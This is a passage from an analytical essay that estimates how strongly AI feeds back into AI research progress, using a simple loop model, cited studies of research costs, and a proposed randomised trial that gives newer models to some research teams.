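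The 80% also applies only to the acceleration, not to progress as a whole. Suppose Anthropic's pace had risen from 10 points a year to 15, and AI accounted for 80% of the rise. AI would have contributed 4 of the 15 points, so $r$ would be about 0.27 in the simple model. A loop of that strength adds only about a third to the pace that outside inputs would give alone.

The same post describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up while each unit of progress cost more. Rising costs make output alone a poor guide to a loop's strength, but they don't rule out a strong loop, because a company may choose to spend more when its research is going well.

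A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams while others keep an older one. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial of this general kind to measure the benefit of extra capability. If the newer model scored 5 points higher on Epoch's index, and each point raised productivity by 15%, the teams using it would be about twice as productive. A difference that large should be visible within months if the laboratory measured finished research rather than lines of code.
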